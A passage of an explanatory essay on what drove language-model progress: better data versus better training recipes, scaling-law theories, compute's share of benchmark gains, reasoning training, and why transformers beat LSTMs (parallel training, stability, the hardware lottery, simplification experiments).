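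They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text. Their compute-equivalent gains are therefore for reaching a given score, not a given loss.

With $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data raised the score by 12.0 points, while six years of better recipes raised it by 3.7. Patel and Han also fitted the 49 scores with a model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points. This model explained 88 per cent of the variance. The other 12 per cent includes noise as well as any interactions between data and recipes, so they conclude that the gains from the two are mostly independent.

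### Why the gains don't multiply

If the gains in compute were independent, replacing both the corpus and the recipe should give $12.0 \times 3.7$, or about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years (11 to 20 across their error bars). If all these gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, a better recipe gives a factor of 3.7 on the old corpus but only $15/12$, or 1.25, on the better one.

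This is compatible with effects on scores that add up. As an invented example, suppose a better recipe adds 2.3 points on any corpus. If scores on the old corpus rise by 4 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the recipe gives the same gain as multiplying compute by $10^{2.3/4}$, or 3.8. If scores on the new corpus rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase, the equivalent factor is $10^{2.3/10}$, or 1.7. So the 88 per cent figure is evidence that the effects on scores are mostly independent at one budget, but it doesn't show that the savings in compute are independent.

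The 3.7 figure for recipes also leaves out the largest change in design, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the figure covers only later refinements to the transformer and its training. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch by 2023.

The figure for data depends heavily on the benchmarks. The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. Some developers of newer corpora also train a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model's performance. If they judge performance by similar benchmarks,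 part of the 12.0 measures how well the data suits the test, which is close to what Millidge claimed about Qwen3.

Recipes can also rank differently on benchmarks than on loss. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored lower on benchmarks than GPT-2's, although it had a lower loss on held-out text from one of the newer corpora. Patel and Han think noise in the benchmarks may explain this. They also say the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars show, because they could tune only a few settings.

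All the runs were small. The largest compute budget was enough to train a model with 300 million weights on about 5.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a million times as much compute. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so training a large model would mean repeating the same text many times, which usually works worse than using a bigger corpus of lower average quality.

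Small runs probably also underestimate the value of better recipes. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of model research was to make larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and researchers have to fix these problems before they can use more compute. A gain measured at $10^{19}$ FLOP includes little of this benefit, because GPT-2's recipe still works at that size.

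### A much cheaper GPT-2

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at a saving in money instead of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about \$43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training program, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for \$73, about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of the saving.

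| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's estimate that computing per dollar grows 30 per cent a year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess, informed by published experiments |
| Software that uses the hardware better | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

The four factors multiply to exactly 600, so Byrnes presumably chose at least one of them to produce that total. He presents the breakdown as a check that his general view is plausible, and says he didn't examine it in detail. The argument for a large data factor is that nanochat trains on carefully selected educational pages, while GPT-2 trained on pages linked on Reddit, and the tests measure reasoning and knowledge.

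The total is fixed, so an error in one factor changes the others. A commenter on Byrnes's post reported that large training runs achieved 30 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38 and 55 per cent in later runs. If better use of the hardware gave nanochat only a factor of 1.5, and the hardware and algorithm figures were right, the data would have to account for a factor of 13 instead of 8.

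Byrnes and the same commenter also disagreed about Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter cited this as a large gain made without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so ordinary differences in data could explain the result. We can't tell which explanation is right without a training run that changes only the data.

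Some of the disagreement is about how to categorize improvements. When developers train a classifier to select web pages, they get a better corpus, but they need a learning algorithm to do it. Synthetic text is even harder to categorize, because its quality depends on the model that wrote it. A better architecture can therefore improve the next model's training data, and a method that counts data separately attributes none of that improvement to the architecture.

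The answer also depends on how researchers measure performance. Ho and colleagues estimated progress in reaching a given loss on standard texts. Byrnes argues that better training data only slightly helps models reach that loss. Training a model on exam questions, for example, won't make it much better at predicting an old news article. If Byrnes is right, better data explains little of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, even if it explains most of the recent improvement on benchmarks.

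### Data that teaches a model to learn from its context

The right data can make training cheaper, and it can also affect what a model learns to do. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of the training data produce in-context learning. They trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters because they could control exactly how often each character appeared and with which label.

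Each training sequence had eight images of characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. A character's label was the same throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising it. In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy the label from an earlier example.

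To see which method a model had learned, the researchers showed it four examples each of two kinds of character it had never seen, and labelled the two kinds 0 and 1 at random. The model could not answer from memory, and guessing between the two labels would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The models did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty, and also when the training data had more kinds of character. With only 100 kinds, each appears often enough for a model to memorise its label, but with 1,600 each is rare, and looking back at the context helps sooner. Giving each character several possible labels, with only one in use within a sequence, had a similar effect.

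Ordinary text has all these properties. A surname may be rare in the whole corpus but appear ten times in one news story, and it may refer to someone else in the next. So training a model to predict text rewards it for using the preceding context, although nobody designed the text for that purpose.

In these experiments, better in-context learning usually meant worse memory for the labels. Models did well at both only when a few characters were very common and most were rare. The researchers made the frequency of the $r$-th most common character proportional to $1/r^s$, and the best value of $s$ was about 1. Words in natural languages have roughly the same value. At that value, the model memorised the ten most common characters and learned the rest from context. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

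The architecture also had to be right. When the researchers replaced the transformer with an LSTM or an older recurrent network with the same number of layers and weights, neither did better than guessing on the new characters under any setting they tried. But transformers also failed when their training data had too few bursty sequences or too few kinds of character. This is a real case of the pattern in the first section's invented example, where much of an ability appears only when the design and the data are both good. Patel and Han could hardly have found an interaction this strong, because all their recipes were transformers and all their corpora were natural text.

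Chan and colleagues tested only small models on images, and the recurrent models they tested were all old designs. Their result probably doesn't extend to every model without attention, since the newer Mamba-2 can look up numbers in a short phone book.

### Does the data determine the scaling exponent?

Several theories try to derive from properties of the data how fast loss falls as models and datasets grow. If they are right, a better architecture might reach a given loss with less data, but each tenfold increase in data would still remove the same share of the reducible loss.

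The oldest of these theories is geometric. It treats each input as a point and assumes that the points lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions. To halve the distance between neighbouring training examples, one needs $2^d$ times as many of them, so with $D$ examples the typical distance is proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. If the model's error grows with the fourth power of the distance to the nearest example, then

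$$\text{reducible loss} \propto \big(D^{-1/d}\big)^4 = D^{-4/d}$$

With 40 dimensions, the exponent is 0.1, so ten times as much data removes about 21 per cent of the reducible loss. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed the same exponent for the number of weights.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to dataset size. In experiments with image classifiers, changing the images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponent, but merging the categories into broader ones did not. That fits a theory in which the inputs determine the exponent, though the predicted link with $d$ was much clearer for artificial data than for real images. The theory is also harder to apply to language, because tokens are separate symbols with no obvious smooth surface.

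Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start instead from separate pieces of knowledge and skill. They suppose that a model learns these pieces in order of usefulness, and that the $k$-th piece helps with a share of predictions

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

After the model has learned the first $n$ pieces, the reducible loss comes from all the others, and adding up their shares gives a total proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every piece takes the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to the number of weights $N$, so the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, they assume that the model needs $\tau$ examples of a piece to learn it. The last piece it learns then satisfies $D\,p_n = \tau$, so

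$$n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \text{reducible loss} \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

This threshold would also explain how a better corpus can save so much compute on particular tests. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and appears once in every 10 million tokens. A model would need 10 billion tokens to learn it, but only 1 billion if the skill appeared once per million. The extra examples displace other text, though, so some other skills become rarer and take longer to learn. On this account, Qwen3 could easily be better than Llama 2 at mathematics and worse on old forum posts.

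Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 small artificial problems that appeared with very different frequencies. The network learned each problem abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but its average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that a graph of the frequencies has a slope of −1.08. The researchers grouped tokens that seemed to depend on the same skill, and the group sizes gave a slope of −1.24. They estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test could not have ruled out much. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of all at once, which the theory can explain only if most predictions depend on many skills.

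*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both their theory and the geometric theory from one model of the data. When the data falls into many separate clusters, the clusters act like Michaud and colleagues' skills, although the network learns them gradually and in parallel. In other cases, the loss depends on how finely the network can approximate a continuous distribution, as in the geometric theory.

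### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate an exponent from measurements of real text. Their theory is about how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance $n$ between them grows, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a corpus of $P$ tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about $P^{-1/2}$. The model can detect a real link only if it is stronger than that, so the longest useful distance is

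$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Seeing more of the earlier text also makes the next token less uncertain. The uncertainty falls towards its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$, which gives

$$\text{reducible loss} \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the researchers measured $\beta = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.325$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text would make the useful context about 3.7 times as long and remove about 35 per cent of the reducible loss. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When the researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, the results roughly matched both predictions without any adjustment to the theory.

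The architecture still matters in this theory, which assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever links the data reveals. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this. They suggest that many deep designs, possibly including state-space models, have the same exponent but different coefficients. The comparison of Olmo Hybrid's design with a transformer fits that suggestion, because the exponents did not clearly differ but the hybrid's coefficient was lower. However, the useful context in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and they don't know whether the theory holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read whole books.

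*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives reasons for caution about all these theories. One is that fitting a curve without the irreducible loss can make its exponent look less than half its true size. For the Pythia models, including the irreducible loss nearly doubles the exponent that Michaud and colleagues used. That would move their predicted slope to roughly −1.16, closer to the −1.24 they measured. The same problem may affect Cagnetta and colleagues' test, which rescales the whole loss instead of only the part above the irreducible loss.

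Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on data with no power laws in it. They built a network of about 8,000 points with random links and generated sequences by moving from each point to a random neighbour. The loss still fell as a power law, so a power law in the loss isn't evidence of one in the data. As they made the data more like real language, the exponent for model size fell from 0.98, for text in which each token depends only on the one before, to about 0.5, for text generated by a two-layer transformer. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5.

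Their random sequences also show that the data alone doesn't determine the exponent. A program could learn these sequences by counting how often each point follows another, and its reducible loss would fall in proportion to $1/D$, an exponent of 1. The transformers had an average exponent of about 0.75 on the same kind of data.

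## Is it the simplicity of the transformer that lets it use more compute?

Better data and better designs make each unit of training compute more useful, but developers have also used far more compute, mostly to train larger transformers with the same basic design. The transformer may have succeeded because it can make use of so much compute, and it may be able to do that because it is simple. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

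### Size matters more than shape

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings. When they changed the models' shape but kept the number of weights about the same, a model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, were clearly off the trend between loss and number of weights.

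In their fitted law, loss falls with the number of weights $N$ as $N^{-0.076}$ when there is plenty of data. Their largest model has two million times as many weights as their smallest, which divides the loss by about 3. Lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 1.5 times as many weights, so an eightfold change in depth changed the loss less than doubling the number of weights would. But all these models alternate attention with MLPs, so the result covers only the dimensions of a transformer, not which operations it contains.

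### How much of the improvement came from compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure compute's share of the progress in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and corrected them for guessing. If $y$ is a model's score and $C$ its training compute, their equation is

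$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{remainder}$$

The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures progress that developers share. The developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder captures what is particular to one model. Mertens and colleagues found $\beta = 0.79$, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds $y/(1-y)$ by $e^{0.79}$, or 2.2. A model that scored 30 per cent would score 49 per cent.

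Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent is in the remainder. Compute explains much more at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent. The table breaks down the difference between their scores, measured as the change in $\ln(y/(1-y))$.

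| Source | Change |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total (with rounding) | +2.5 |

According to these figures, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues also give compute's share of each model's score, which is 77 per cent for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. The change between the models is easier to interpret, because the share for a single model depends on how much compute is treated as zero.

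Compute probably does dominate at the frontier, but the size of its contribution is uncertain. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size or the amount of text it was trained on, so the compute figure uses an outsider's estimates. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9. Compute still dominated when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models with such estimates. The contribution also depends on the slope $\beta$, which was only 0.47 in a separate fit to the larger half of the major developers' models. With that slope, the extra compute would contribute 1.7, and shared progress would be equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, instead of 7.5 times as in the main fit. The separate fit used only 61 models, so it isn't reliable either.

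Compute also dominates partly because it grew so much. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, and two models from one company can differ about 40-fold in efficiency. The equation has no term for architecture, so a better design or better data would count as shared progress if everyone adopted it, and as part of the developer's advantage if it stayed secret.

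### Reasoning training

Developers have also improved models without a new architecture or much more training compute. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that writes intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it on examples of such steps and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour the steps that lead to good answers.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, to match o1. It bases this on a curve relating training compute to test scores in earlier GPT models. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute, whereas reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent. Across several pairs of models, the gains ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of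 100, with a central estimate of about 10. About half the gain came from training and half from letting the model write for longer, which means a factor of about 3 from each if the total is 10.

Epoch AI considers this improvement plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer on the same benchmarks. It is larger than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, but much smaller than Gundlach and colleagues' 352. The improvement also varies between tasks. Reasoning models did much better at mathematics, but barely better at creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

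Training compute therefore no longer tracks ability as closely as it did. GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an index of the best models' abilities rises by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, although other things changed at the same time. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their analysis because their data didn't include the compute used while answering. When the ten excluded models were added, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

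We can only infer that the architecture stayed fixed, because OpenAI and the other leading American laboratories don't publish the designs of their best models. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on. DeepSeek does publish its designs, and its R1 is a reasoning version of V3. But V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so Epoch AI couldn't use the pair to estimate a gain.

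### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made quick progress, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. In his chess example, most researchers had worked on encoding an understanding of the game, but a program that used massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Another of his examples is speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

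Sutton says that building human knowledge into a method tends to complicate it and make it less able to take advantage of computation. But the advantage he describes comes from leaving out hand-written knowledge, and a shorter description is a side effect. His account of computer vision allows some built-in structure. It includes networks that use convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image and so assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

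The lesson is a good reason to expect neural networks to beat programs with hand-written grammars. It is less help in explaining why transformers replaced LSTMs, because an LSTM contains no grammar either. Both are general learning methods with short descriptions, so transformers must have replaced LSTMs for some other reason.

Beren Millidge, who made the case for the importance of data in the previous section, published a more detailed account of scaling in August 2026. He argues that simply making a model bigger usually fails, and that larger models reliably do better only when developers meet five conditions:

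1. Training has an objective that the model can't satisfy with a trick. Next-token prediction qualifies, because the only way to lower the loss is to assign better probabilities.
2. The data has enough learnable structure that a larger model always has something more to learn.
3. The architecture can express that structure, and its internal numbers and training signals stay in a workable range as it grows.
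4. The optimiser can keep lowering the loss in large models. AdamW can, while plain SGD generally can't.
5. The hardware and software can run the training without subtle errors, some of which do damage only in large models.

Only the third condition is about architecture, so a simple design can't fully explain scaling. Millidge suggests that the transformer may be the first of a class of general designs that train in parallel, and that it is one of the simplest. It is general because attention can compare any two positions and the MLPs can compute almost any function at one position. (The usual position encoding is less neutral, since it favours nearby tokens.) He thinks more elaborate members of the class can improve on the transformer. Millidge acknowledges that much of this is a practitioner's judgment, but parts of it can be tested.

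### Every position at once

An LSTM processes a text in order because its state after each token depends on its state after the previous one. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ the state, then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

For a text of 4,096 tokens, one LSTM layer therefore needs 4,096 steps in sequence, however many chips are available. In a transformer, the vector at a position depends on earlier positions only through the layer below. During training, the whole text is already known, so each layer can process all 4,096 positions together. With $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order is

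$$\text{LSTM: } n + L - 1, \qquad \text{transformer: } L$$

if the work of one layer at one position counts as a step. (The LSTM figure assumes that a higher layer starts as soon as the layer below has processed the first token.) For 32 layers and 4,096 tokens, that makes 4,127 steps for the LSTM and 32 for the transformer. The transformer doesn't do less arithmetic. Each attention head compares about 8.4 million pairs of positions in such a text, but it can compare them at the same time.

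An LSTM can use its chips more fully by processing many texts in each batch, which is the text a model processes between weight updates. But Kaplan and colleagues found that the best batch size for their largest models was about 1 to 2 million tokens, and much larger batches waste compute. A batch of 2 million tokens contains about 490 texts of 4,096 tokens, so an LSTM layer would process about 490 tokens at each step, one from each text, while a transformer layer could process all 2 million together. The transformer has this advantage in training and when reading a prompt, but when it writes, it has to produce one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

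Parallel training doesn't require attention. Suppose a recurrent layer updates its memory by a rule that is linear in the memory:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the input to the layer. Two updates in a row give

$$h_{t+1} = (a_{t+1}a_t)\,h_{t-1} + (a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1})$$

which is another update of the same kind. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover 4,096 tokens in 12 rounds, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. State-space models such as Mamba depend on this property. An LSTM can't use it, because its state also passes through curves and helps to determine the next update.

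So a small change to the recurrence removes the LSTM's main practical disadvantage and hardly changes the length of the description. But parallel training can't explain the whole gap between LSTMs and transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs fell behind in a comparison that counted arithmetic operations rather than training time.

### Getting corrections through the network

Part of the remaining gap may come from how easily each design can learn. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the loss. It calculates this effect by working backwards from the output, multiplying the effects of the layers in between. If each of 48 layers shrank the signal to 0.8 of its size, only $0.8^{48}$, or about one part in 45,000, would reach the first layer. If each layer multiplied the signal by 1.2, it would grow more than 6,000-fold.

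The residual stream gives the signal another route. Layer $\ell$ adds its output to the stream, so

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad \frac{\partial x_{\ell+1}}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial x_\ell}$$

The identity matrix $I$ means that part of the signal passes through each layer unchanged. The signal can still grow too large as the layers' contributions add up, which is one reason transformers also have normalisation.

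An LSTM has a similar route through time, because it updates its memory by adding to it. But at every token it also multiplies the old contents by a factor that lets it forget. If the factor is 0.99, a signal that travels back 1,000 tokens shrinks to about 0.00004 of its size. Attention connects two positions that far apart in a single layer, which should make it easier to learn that a name on one page matters on the next. This advantage remains when researchers measure compute only by the number of arithmetic operations, but existing comparisons don't separate it from the effect of the LSTM's small memory.

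### The hardware lottery

A design that fits the available chips can succeed even if it isn't the best one. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for ideas that succeed because they suit existing hardware and software. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. That changed in the 2000s, when researchers began to use graphics processors, which engineers had developed for games and films. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

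The transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so it fits the hardware that earlier networks had made popular. Companies then design new chips for the networks that already sell. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs \$30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so building one for an untested idea is risky. She describes capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces text by gradually removing noise.

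Hooker concedes that it is difficult to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, but there is some evidence about the transformer. If its only advantage were speed on current chips, it would not beat the original LSTM when both use the same number of arithmetic operations, but it does. The hardware lottery may still have affected that comparison indirectly, because researchers have tuned transformers far more than LSTMs. The newer recurrent designs also suit current chips, and they come much closer to the transformer, which suggests that a design almost has to fit the hardware to use a lot of compute.

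### Designs that are too simple

If simplicity were the reason for the transformer's success, even simpler designs should do at least as well. One way to get a simpler design is to remove everything except attention. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that without residual connections and MLPs, the vectors at different positions quickly become identical. Let $r$ measure how much the vectors differ. For a layer with one head, their bound is

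$$r_{\text{next}} \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt d}\, r^3$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. If the fraction equals 1, for example, and $r$ starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Attention averages vectors, which makes them more alike. And once they are alike, every position computes nearly the same shares, so the next averages are even closer together. At that point, the network can't tell the positions apart, and adding more layers makes this worse.

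The bound guarantees a collapse only when the weights are small enough, but Dong and colleagues found in experiments that collapse happens much more widely. Residual connections prevent it, because each position's own vector can bypass the averaging. MLPs slow it down, and normalisation doesn't help. The proof is for attention in both directions, whereas in GPT-2 each position gives later positions a share of zero. But GPT-style models also collapse when researchers remove the residual connections around attention.

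A plain MLP that takes in the whole text is even simpler than a transformer. It is easy to run in parallel, and in theory a wide enough one can approximate any continuous function. But with 4,096 positions and 768 numbers at each, it would have 3.1 million inputs. A single layer with as many outputs would need about 10 trillion weights, compared with 7.1 million in a layer of GPT-2 small. The MLP would also have to learn the same phrase separately for every position where it could appear. A transformer avoids this by using the same weights at every position.

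### Taking parts out of the transformer

A more careful test is to remove one part at a time and fix any problems this causes. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023) starts from the view that standard transformer layers are "far from simple", since small changes to the arrangement of their parts can make a model slow or impossible to train. The experiments used an 18-layer GPT-style model trained on computer code.

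When they simply took out the residual connections around attention, the model suffered the collapse that Dong and colleagues had described. To prevent it, they replaced the matrix $A$ of attention shares with

$$\alpha I + \beta A - \gamma C$$

Here $C$ contains the shares that attention would give if all its scores were zero, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned numbers that start at 1. The queries start at zero, so $A$ equals $C$ and only $I$ is left. At the beginning of training, each position passes on its own vector, much as it would through the separate residual connection that was removed.

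With this change, He and Hofmann could also remove the value matrices in all but the first layer and the matrices that mix the heads' results. This cut the model from 167 million weights to 146 million, with almost no loss of training speed per step. They could drop the remaining residual connections too by running attention and the MLP side by side instead of one after the other. In a test with BERT, which fills in missing words, the most compact version that kept normalisation had 16 per cent fewer weights than the standard design and trained 16 per cent faster. It scored 78.3 on a set of language tasks against the standard design's 78.9, a difference within the noise.

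Removing normalisation was harder. Without it, the model learned slightly more slowly per step, and it produced invalid numbers on a few texts when adapted to new tasks. All the models tested had between 100 and 300 million weights, so the results may not hold for large ones.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, had more success at a larger scale by replacing normalisation with a fixed type of curve:

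$$\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The curve is nearly straight for small inputs and flattens out for large ones. They chose it because normalisation in trained models had much the same effect, leaving most values in proportion and squashing the few extreme ones. In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the final loss was never more than 0.01 higher than with normalisation, and average scores on 15 tasks were the same. They trained these models without normalisation from the start, whereas Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from finished models to make them easier to analyse.

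For language models, however, Zhu and colleagues had to adjust the starting value of $\alpha$ and add a learned scale after the embeddings to make the replacement work. They trained on 200 billion tokens, only about three per weight for the largest model. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, describe the method as fragile in deep networks and add a calculation that keeps the curve's inputs within bounds. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a similar curve does better than normalisation on images, speech and DNA.

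Leaving out normalisation with no replacement is much riskier. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) found that GPT-2-style models with 1 to 350 million weights failed to train far more often with no normalisation than with any of the five kinds tested. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* found that small models trained most reliably when they kept the last normalisation, though an extra penalty on the scale of the output could partly replace it. Training seems to need something that controls the size of the numbers, but not necessarily normalisation.

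### Parallelism and stability against simplicity

These experiments fit an explanation based on stable training better than one based on simplicity. Pure attention is simpler than a transformer, but it fails because it loses the differences between positions. He and Hofmann's layers have fewer parts than a standard transformer's and do work, but only because a special formula and carefully chosen starting values make up for the missing parts, and these take longer to specify.

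Developers have also made the transformer more complicated when that helped. Mixture-of-experts models need a router, and developers have to keep it from sending most tokens to the same few experts, but the design saves enough compute to justify the added complexity. Hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid add a second kind of layer for moving information between positions, and can learn as much from less text.

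The xLSTM is the most useful comparison because it trains in parallel and can match a plain transformer's loss without attention. Its description is no shorter than the transformer's. This suggests that parallel training, a stable path through many layers and a large enough memory matter more than attention or a short description.

Simplicity may still have helped indirectly. A transformer repeats a few operations many times, so engineers can put a lot of work into making each one fast, and researchers can find good settings on a small model and adapt them to a larger one. But the same is true of xLSTM and Mamba, which also stack identical layers.

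A model that is easy to train at scale won't necessarily have any particular ability, either. A transformer without attention would still train in parallel, and its signals would still travel safely through the residual stream. But each prediction could use only the current token and its position, so the model couldn't learn to continue a story however much compute we used. The recurrent RetNet also trains in parallel, but it had almost no recall, even in hybrids.
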